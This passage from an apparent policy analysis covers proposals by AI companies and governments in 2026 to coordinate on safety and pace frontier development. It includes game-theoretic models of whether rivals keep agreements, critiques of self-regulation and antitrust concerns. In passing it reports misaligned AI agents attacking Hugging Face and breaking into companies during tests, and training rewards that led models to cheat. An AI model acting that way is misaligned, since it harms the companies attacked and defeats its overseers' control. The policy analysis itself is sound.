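Some companies have nonetheless accepted delays on their own. OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face attack. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that no specific security incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. A company can evidently tolerate a delay of some weeks, but these cases are little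 evidence of whether it could tolerate a delay of a year.

Competition may also reward safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices at one company push the others to match them. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is his own account, but it is plausible for practices that recruits can see. The effect is likely to be weaker for the design of training rewards, which most recruits can't see.

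Six companies exchange reports through the Frontier Model Forum, which shows that a small group can at least set up a working channel. Some agreements may still be difficult, because the leaders may be close competitors, and Askell and colleagues left open how the number of developers affects the difficulty of cooperating. An agreement on testing methods could be useful even if only three companies signed it. A limit on the pace of development is more demanding, because each signatory risks falling behind companies that have not signed.

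Developers know things that nobody else does, such as how many of their training tasks are defective. But outsiders with enough access can evidently help write the rules too. When OpenAI let staff from METR and Redwood Research study the Hugging Face attack, those staff reached their own view of what the agents had been trying to do. The developers' understanding is also limited, since even experts may find it extremely difficult to measure how safe a model is.

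Slow legislation is a good reason for companies to start cooperating before the law requires it, but a much weaker reason to leave the law out. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. He points out that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the leading developers' software. The stalled executive order on a standards body fits his complaint. He still wants more government involvement. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he calls for rigorous testing and auditing like that required for cars, aircraft and drugs, with government power to block or reverse the release of models that fail.

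### From common standards to limits on pace

In 2026 company leaders and staff asked for different kinds of cooperation. Some wanted common standards, and others wanted the means to slow development later if necessary. By the autumn Amodei wanted to slow it immediately.

Altman's proposal of 1 July was mainly about standards. His US-led forum would bring together governments and independent experts to set accepted standards and analyse the abilities and risks of AI systems. Demis Hassabis proposed his own standards body two weeks later. Neither plan depended on slowing development, but Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, named Hassabis as a supporter of having that option when she signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

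The interest in slowing down came largely from a newer concern, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. On 4 June Anthropic published an essay on the subject, *When AI Builds Itself*. Tom's Hardware reports from the essay that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The essay also describes an eightfold rise in the average amount of code that Anthropic's people shipped each quarter, compared with 2021–2025. Code volume is only a rough measure of research progress, and Anthropic stressed that full self-improvement had not yet arrived.

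Anthropic argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that society and alignment research could catch up. But it wrote, in a passage quoted by the American foreign-policy think tank CFR, that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree to it. It also warned, as The Irish Times reported in *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), that a company slowing down alone could make things less safe if less cautious developers carried on. Anthropic promised research and practical help towards the systems that a credible pause would require, including a way to check that everyone had stopped.

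*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, similarly asked for help in developing the "technical and governance tools" to slow down, rather than for an immediate slowdown. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures. OpenAI also responded as a company, saying that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

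Amodei went further in September. He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI was speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents could do together. He did not want to halt training. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. His plan has three steps:

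- Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, examine its training and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

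Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable agents. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the proposal.

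By the end of November Amodei was asking for legislation with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. On the same day Altman called for a limit on "how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", which could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. Companies could agree on one of these limits without agreeing on the other, because a speed limit controls how quickly developers reach a given level of ability, while Altman's would cap the level itself for a time.

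Some think Amodei's position doesn't go far enough. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, far longer than the US lead over China. The disagreement is largely about how long alignment research needs. A few American companies could plausibly provide much of that time if a year or two is enough, but they would need China's cooperation if it takes many years.

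### Who should act first

Altman has endorsed slowing down alone more readily than Anthropic did in its June essay. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down by itself before and would do so again. He said that companies should not train a model unless they could make an "extremely strong case" that humans would be able to control it. EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026) also reports this test. According to *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he said that even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable and that competition was no excuse for hasty decisions. Taken literally, his test requires a company without such a case to hold back even if its competitors do not. But he did not say who would judge whether the case was strong enough, and a company facing a close competitor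 has an obvious reason to judge its own case generously.

Schulman wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the US government got involved. Most of the other proposals gave governments a larger role. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support. Swartz (2026) reports in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards* that Amodei and Altman both asked for government intervention rather than self-regulation at the Security Council. That put them at odds with President Trump, whose officials wanted the industry to agree on standards first.

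## The case against relying on the companies

Critics of industry coordination disagree about what should replace it. Some want governments to write binding rules and punish companies that break them. Others think that safety rules, whoever writes them, will shield the leading companies from competition. Advocates of openness want developers to publish their models and methods so that anyone can look for faults. Many people who distrust self-regulation would welcome a federal licensing agency, for example, but some critics of the leading companies fear one.

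### Binding rules from governments

An industry body that depends on its members' money has a reason to go easy on them. Suppose SAFA's founders paid for it, and its auditors then found that OpenAI had ignored a safety standard. SAFA would have to punish one of its three main backers, and OpenAI could respond by leaving, whereas it couldn't opt out of a law. The people running SAFA would know about this risk from the start, so they might write standards that every founder already met, or avoid looking very hard for breaches.

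Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in a television interview aired on 27 September 2026, "No one thinks self-regulation is enough." According to Geo News' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026), he wanted Congress to require safeguards and monitoring. He did not object to a "kill switch" that would let federal authorities halt an AI model, but he thought it would not be enough without other safeguards. He did not expect such rules to hinder the industry dramatically.

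Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs until early 2025 and now a partner at the investment firm Hiro Capital, had made a similar argument three days earlier. Constantin (2026), in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, reports that he called for baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for every developer, though not necessarily for testing before release. His reasoning was partly political. He saw the cancellation of many American data-centre projects as a sign of a public revolt against AI, and he expected the revolt to get worse without such standards. This is a reason to think self-regulation won't last, but it doesn't show that self-regulation is ineffective.

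The most detailed demand came on 22 September from leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain among the signatories. The signatories want mandatory testing of frontier models before launch and enough access for qualified outside experts to assess the risks. Governments would coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. The signatories also asked UN members to consider a new international body that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds.

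The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The signatories therefore have little direct power over what most frontier developers do in their own laboratories, but they control access to their markets. The European Union's safeguards have been mandatory since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a model provider 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to *Bill Gates met en garde contre le risque*, an article on Developpez.com. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August. The fine on a full year's revenue at that rate would be almost $2 billion. None of the industry's voluntary agreements carries a stated financial penalty.

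Mandatory testing before launch would still miss much of the problem. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, and not every model involved was meant for launch, so a law would also have to cover the safety of the tests and internal deployment. Companies could share reports only of incidents they had noticed, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice its earliest one.

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, would rely more on the courts. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she accuses AI companies of trying to escape ordinary law by asking for their own regulator, protection from state laws and immunity from the rules against collusion. She would strengthen existing law and add new safety laws. She argues that if a company may have to pay for the harm its product causes, investors won't finance a very dangerous product and the company won't build it.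 She points out that liability made cars safer and that lawsuits forced drugmakers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She would also have state attorneys general and private plaintiffs enforce the law, so that a company with too much influence over a federal agency would still face other enforcers.

Her account of investors looks too optimistic. Kahn reports that a funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, although its chief executive had been warning publicly about catastrophic risks for years. A disaster could also cost more than the company responsible could pay, as Askell and colleagues pointed out, so the threat of damages would deter too little. Narechania and Sitaraman conclude in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that rules set in advance are likely to work better than enforcement after the event. They are writing about antitrust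 enforcement rather than injury claims, but setting rules in advance matters even more when the harm may be irreversible.

Supporters of cooperation can reply that governments may act too late or act badly. Clegg himself calls the EU's AI Act a "dog's dinner" because the Commission proposed it before ChatGPT existed and legislators then added new parts to an old design. In the United States, Trump dismissed calls for new AI laws as a "hoax" in September. For now, the alternative to voluntary cooperation may be no common rules at all. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that competing developers could reduce catastrophic risks by testing models jointly, sharing information and pooling resources. They could also learn in practice which tests are useful, and a legislature could later make those tests compulsory.

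This is a good reply as long as voluntary agreements don't take the pressure off legislators. The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 expected regulation to replace them, but three years later the United States had no comparable federal law. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* accuses the technology industry of "fickle policy promises", because companies spent 2023 insisting that they favoured regulation, then changed their position. It is hard to know whether the commitments delayed a law. Some supporters of cooperation, including Amodei, also want binding rules, so much of this dispute is about whether to trust companies until such rules exist.

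### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

Other critics think cooperation on safety mainly helps the companies that are already ahead. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the leading companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they still propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. The Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Four consumers have also sued over an alleged agreement to slow AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

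David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open models as competitors. Sacks also opposes a federal agency, which he compares to the DMV, the department that licenses American drivers. He predicts that models would wait for approval while Chinese developers carried on. Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that large companies don't need to capture the rules because the companies created them.

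Sacks distrusts the regulator as well as the companies, but other critics of the leading companies do want regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is necessary, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Winnipeg Free Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to leaving AI safety to a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley". Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere could end up following rules that its larger competitors had written.

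These critics often claim both that companies exaggerate the danger, or choose their remedies, to make money, and that the rules would protect those companies from competition. Either claim could be true without the other. A sincere company might propose a rule that happened to ruin its smaller competitors. A cynical one might back a rule only because it already complied, and the rule could still make everyone safer.

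The evidence on motive is mostly circumstantial, and it applies to both sides. Anthropic would gain if customers had fewer alternatives, but opponents of restrictions on open models have commercial interests too. Techdirt, a technology blog, quotes reporting that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to tighten restrictions, securing their lead. Several of these companies make open models or sell hardware to businesses that use them. Their executives privately built an argument that open models were good for the world and for American innovation. Google was later one of the three companies planning SAFA, so it probably has interests on both sides.

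Effects are easier to analyse, because they depend on how a rule works. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller argues that mandatory testing and complicated compliance rules are barriers to entry, since a rich company can pay for them and a ten-person start-up can't. The basic economics are sound, because a $10 million audit would take about 0.015% of a year's revenue from a company earning $65 billion but could bankrupt a start-up. Miller adds that limits on open models would push smaller firms out of the market and leave their customers dependent on companies such as Anthropic.

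Amodei replies that a rule can exempt small companies. He wrote in August that many of the rules Anthropic had supported either excluded companies below a certain revenue or training expenditure, or applied only to the most advanced models. He said Anthropic tried to design proposals that slowed down frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. Exemptions largely address Miller's example of the ten-person start-up, but they are less help to a mid-sized company that wants to reach the frontier, because it would take on the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor.

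The effect of a limit on pace depends on who has to obey it. If only three leading companies agree to slow down, other developers have a chance to catch up, so the agreement is a poor way to protect the companies' lead. A law that extended the same limit to their challengers would protect it much better. A standards body could have a similar effect without a law if large customers refused to buy from developers that lacked its approval. Whether cooperation shields the leaders from competition therefore depends more on the rules for membership and accreditation, which SAFA's founders had yet to settle in September, than on anyone's sincerity.

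A rule may also favour large companies and still be worth having. Kahn gives the example of food-safety rules, which big restaurant chains probably find easier to follow than small cafés do. The public is better off with the rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is a little generous to the AI industry, because opening a restaurant is much cheaper than training a frontier model and a few companies already dominate the frontier. But it does show that an advantage to incumbents isn't enough to discredit a safety rule. Assessing a rule requires weighing the reduction in risk against the loss of competition, and considering whether a different rule could reduce risk as much with less harm to competition.

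An unnamed antitrust expert quoted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) responded to a question about AI safety cooperation by saying that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The same expert thought current law could handle legitimate cooperation and wanted the authorities to give companies prompt guidance on the limits. An article supporting cooperation in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that fear of antitrust enforcement can deter cautious companies from working together. It recommends protecting safety collaboration while keeping the core principles of antitrust law.

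### Openness as a remedy for secrecy

Cooperation among closed developers could make each of them better informed without informing anyone else. The Frontier Model Forum's exchanges are confidential, and SAFA's auditors might well report in private too. If secrecy is part of the problem, the more direct remedy is for developers to publish what they know.

The reruns that led Anthropic to revise its explanation of its break-ins show how openness could help. University researchers with access to the weights and transcripts could have run the same experiments in July, and they would have had no reputation to protect. Outsiders have already caught things that developers missed or kept quiet about, including the attack on Hugging Face and the edits to the coding wiki.

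In August 2026, Sacks made a broader argument for openness, writing that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas he and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". His argument is mainly about power, since a small group that controls the best models could abuse its position or make a mistake that nobody else can correct. Some critics also think that developers use security as an excuse. ProMarket, which covers competition policy, reports their view that the alarm about Claude Mythos was a marketing gimmick that gave Anthropic a pretext for not sharing the model. The article itself warns that a coalition of companies formed for defensive security work could become a front for a cartel.

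Publishing the weights would spread power less widely than Sacks suggests. Amodei points out that people still need a lot of computing power to train and run open models. Narechania and Sitaraman likewise think open-source development may be an imperfect substitute for other kinds of competition. Outsiders also need more than the weights to fully understand unintended behaviour. Researchers who download a model can test what it does, but they can't see which training tasks were faulty or which rewards led it to cheat. To find that out, they would need the training methods and data, which a company can withhold even when it releases its weights.

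A more serious objection is that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. When the developer of a closed model discovers a fault, it can retrain the model, restrict its use or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can keep using the old version and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The risk is realistic because tests before release miss problems, as Anthropic found in 2026. If the company had relied on those tests and published its models' weights, it could not have recalled them.

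The objection to open release is much weaker for models that are too limited to do serious damage. Releasing them could expose them to far more scrutiny at little risk, and some of what researchers learned would probably apply to stronger models. Amodei himself favours rules that leave room for open-weight models and address their particular risks. It is hard to decide when a model has become too dangerous to publish, especially if the developer has a financial reason to keep it closed.

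Developers could also give outsiders access without releasing the weights, which would let them end the access if something went wrong. OpenAI gave such access to the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who reached the kind of independent judgement that advocates of openness want. But OpenAI chose whom to admit, and a few invited investigators can't replace a large community of researchers who don't need permission. Publishing incident transcripts and defective training tasks would reach that community at less risk than publishing a powerful model, although competitors would learn from them too.

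### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much power private companies should have and how much competition is worth giving up for safety. Better evidence won't settle that. But much of the dispute depends on questions of fact:

1. **Would competitors keep an agreement?** The case for cooperation fails if a company can gain a decisive lead by breaking its promise. Amodei and Altman have both said they are willing to slow down, but neither has yet had to do so for long while a competitor sped up.
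2. **Do industry bodies punish their own members?** Gates and Clegg assume that voluntary schemes are not enough. Other industries have tried self-regulation, sometimes with a government ready to step in.
3. **Do shared training and testing practices reduce unintended behaviour?** If nobody knows how to train a model reliably, a common standard could spread the same mistake to every company.
4. **Can people control models in use?** Human oversight could limit the damage from faults that training leaves behind, but only if people notice the problem and can intervene quickly enough.
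5. **Can outsiders check compliance without seeing everything?** If they can, there is less need for open release. If they can't, even a binding law may be difficult to enforce.
6. **How much cooperation does competition law already allow?** Teachout thinks companies can share safety information without an exemption. A joint limit on pace is a harder case.
7. **How much of the field would an agreement cover, and whom would it shut out?** A small group might leave dangerous models outside its rules. Extending the rules to more developers would close that gap, but could also give the leaders the protection that Sacks and Miller fear.

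## Would rivals keep a safety agreement?

No court enforces a voluntary agreement between competitors, so it lasts only while each company expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. That depends on how much a company could gain before the others noticed, and on how they would respond. These incentives can be analysed more precisely with game theory, and the companies' record since 2023 gives some evidence of how they behave in practice.

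### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers agree to take certain precautions when they train models. In each period, say three months, each developer either takes the precautions or secretly skips them to move faster. Their profits, in arbitrary units, are:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 5 |
| **A races** | A earns 5, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

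If two developers, A and B, played only once, both would race. When B is careful, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by being careful. When B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios described the developers' situation that way in the summer of 2026.

Repetition can change the result. Suppose each developer stays careful until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then both race forever. The threat is believable because a developer whose competitor is racing does better by racing too. Let *k* be the number of periods before the competitor discovers the cheating. Let *d* be the weight a developer gives to profit in the next period compared with profit now (not the *d* in Askell and colleagues' formula). If *d* is 0.9, a profit of 1 next period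 is worth 0.9 now.

A profit of 1 in every period forever is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *d*). The two choices are therefore worth:

- **Keeping the agreement:** 3/(1 − *d*).
- **Cheating:** 5 per period for *k* periods, worth 5(1 − *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*), then 1 per period, worth *d*ᵏ/(1 − *d*). The total is (5 − 4*d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*).

A company keeps the agreement if 3 is at least 5 − 4*d*ᵏ, which means that *d*ᵏ must be at least 1/2.

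| Periods before discovery (*k*) | Lowest *d* at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |

*d*ᵏ is today's value of a dollar that the company will earn when its competitor discovers the cheating. The agreement holds if that dollar is worth at least 50 cents now. Ordinary impatience is rarely a problem. A business that discounts next year's profits by 10% would keep the agreement even if its competitor needed six years to discover cheating, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53. AI developers may discount future profits much more heavily, because they think somebody could win the race before those profits arrive.

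### What weakens or strengthens the agreement

Slow detection gives the cheater more periods with a payoff of 5 and delays the punishment. If *d* is 0.8 per quarter, the agreement survives when discovery takes three quarters (0.8³ is 0.51) but fails when it takes four (0.8⁴ is 0.41). A delay of that length is realistic, since Anthropic needed about seven months to notice its own earliest break-in, and a competitor would have had far less evidence.

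A company will break the agreement for a large enough prize, even when detection is fast. With *d* at 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30, and cheating that lasts one period is worth 5 plus 0.9 × 10, or 14. But if one period's head start gives the cheater a permanent lead, worth 30 from then on instead of 10, cheating is worth 5 plus 0.9 × 30, or 32. The company then cheats although it knows its competitor will find out almost at once, because punishment only deters a company that still has something to lose afterwards. Recursive self-improvement is such a difficult case because a developer might believe that a few months of racing would put it permanently ahead.

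The agreement also fails if both companies know when the game will end. Neither can punish cheating in the last period, so both cheat then. Since both will cheat in the last period anyway, neither has a reason to be careful in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Real companies don't know the date, but their agreement probably weakens as they come to think the end is close.

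A shared loss from accidents, by contrast, makes cheating less attractive. Suppose whenever either company races, each expects to lose *x* per period to lawsuits, emergency bans or attacks by runaway agents. Cheating is then worth *x* less in every period, and the condition becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ (2 − *x*)/4. If *x* is 1, the lowest values of *d* at which the agreement holds fall to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.71 for the three delays in the table. If *x* is 2, neither company gains from cheating even if nobody ever finds out.

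*x* includes only losses that the company itself expects to bear, so harm to outsiders counts only if the law or the public penalises the company for it. How companies perceive the risk also matters. Axios reports that Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that he later spoke of giving society time to prepare for new capabilities. An incident like that may make an agreement easier to reach, though the effect could fade if nothing worse follows.

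Racing forever is a harsh response to a breach that might have been an accident or a false alarm. A limited punishment can be enough if the companies find breaches quickly. With *d* at 0.9, two periods of racing deter cheating that the competitor discovers after one period. If discovery takes four periods, deterrence requires eight periods of racing. Slow detection therefore also makes mistakes more damaging, because the companies need longer punishments to deter cheating.

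### Races with more than two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

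A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The remaining variable, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When μ is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety because differences in capability usually decide the race.

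The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The calculation is simplest if nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting another team win. But it also takes an extra risk of ε in the 1/*n* of races that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

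*s* = μ/(*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. A team in a large field will probably lose anyway, so it risks little by gambling.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

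| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when every team knows every team's capability. The leader can then be completely safe if it is far ahead of the second team, but a narrow lead pushes it to cut precautions. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't react to a close race in this way.

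However, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own if skill matters little (low μ) and enmity (*e*) is low. With two teams, μ at 0.4 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 73% when all capabilities are public and 82% when they are private. Extra teams can also reduce the risk slightly when capabilities are private and μ is high, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

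The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race with one finish, and only the winner's precautions matter. But in 2026, AI models broke into real companies during tests, before any developer had won the race. The model's safest case, in which teams don't know their own capabilities, also no longer applies. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that AI researchers were in that position, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now measure their models constantly and publish many of the scores. The useful comparison today is between the last two columns, where the difference is much smaller and almost disappears with five teams.

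### What competitors should tell one another

Companies in a repeated game have a reason to share information, which the model of a single race leaves out. If they can see each other's conduct, they discover cheating sooner, which makes *k* smaller and the agreement stronger. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make trust harder to build. Their warning against sharing information concerns capabilities, so it applies to news about who is ahead, but not to news of a faulty test environment or a training task that rewards cheating. Most of what the Frontier Model Forum's members have described sharing is of this safer kind, although the Forum's category of "capabilities of concern" comes closer to the dangerous kind.

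A joint limit on pace is harder, because the companies need a common measure of how far each has got. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers compare perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). He published OpenAI's internal measurements as a first step. He acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

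Perplexity per token would need adjusting before it could be used to compare different developers' models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes) than OpenAI's do. This lowers their perplexity per token, so an unadjusted comparison would make them look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

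Publishing such scores could give companies less reason to race if it leads to a limit that everyone keeps. But if companies learn from the scores that two developers are nearly level, and no limit follows, they are in the situation that Armstrong and colleagues found dangerous. An independent body could reduce this risk by collecting the scores and telling the companies only whether anyone has crossed the limit.

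### How companies kept their early promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company got a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

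The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Membership may have helped, but the members were also the leading developers, whose existing practices probably fit the commitments better than those of a company like Salesforce.

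Companies did best where a promise was in their interest anyway. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also a form of advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had red-teamed their models for every risk on the White House's list, and only those two could show that they shared non-public information with the government. On protecting model weights the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but 11 zeros and no full marks can't produce an average that high.)

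A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because for most of the commitments the companies had never agreed to publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep some security details private. Other scores are too generous. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images although they made no models that produced either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other actions undermined it. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

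The study's most important lesson for an agreement between competitors is that broken promises can be hard to detect. Nearly a year and a half after the first companies signed, researchers who had gone through hundreds of documents still couldn't tell whether many of the promises had been kept. In the repeated game, this corresponds to a very large *k*. A company that had ignored its promise to secure its model weights would have looked much like one that had kept it and said nothing.

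The Seoul commitments were easier to check because the safety frameworks were due by February 2025. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a Midas Project press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, states that most of the original signatories did not fully meet the commitment, and names Mistral, Meta and xAI. The Midas Project judged the frameworks' content as well as their date, and Meta and xAI both appear in METR's list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies with published policies when 20 had signed, so at least eight signatories had published none.

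Anyone could see these failures within days, but the other signatories had not agreed on how to respond. Quick detection does little to sustain an agreement if the company that breaks it faces no consequences.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Some companies have written their competitors' behaviour into their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, covers the possibility that another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then change the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, once it has rigorously confirmed what happened. There are three further conditions:

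- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The conditions are real restrictions, but they still allow standards to fall. Suppose OpenAI lowers its safeguards to just above those of a careless competitor. A third company with the same clause could then point to OpenAI and do the same, and eventually the most careless developer would roughly set the level for everyone.

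The reasoning behind the clause also fits misuse much better than unintended behaviour. A criminal who can already use one unprotected model gains little from a second, so OpenAI might add little risk by relaxing its own protections. But a second badly aligned model adds to the risk from the first, because it is another system that could escape from its sandbox or attack somebody.

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without such protections, and this commitment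 did not depend on what anyone else did.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if others don't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes this to a collective action problem: if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

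The new policy includes three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
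| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

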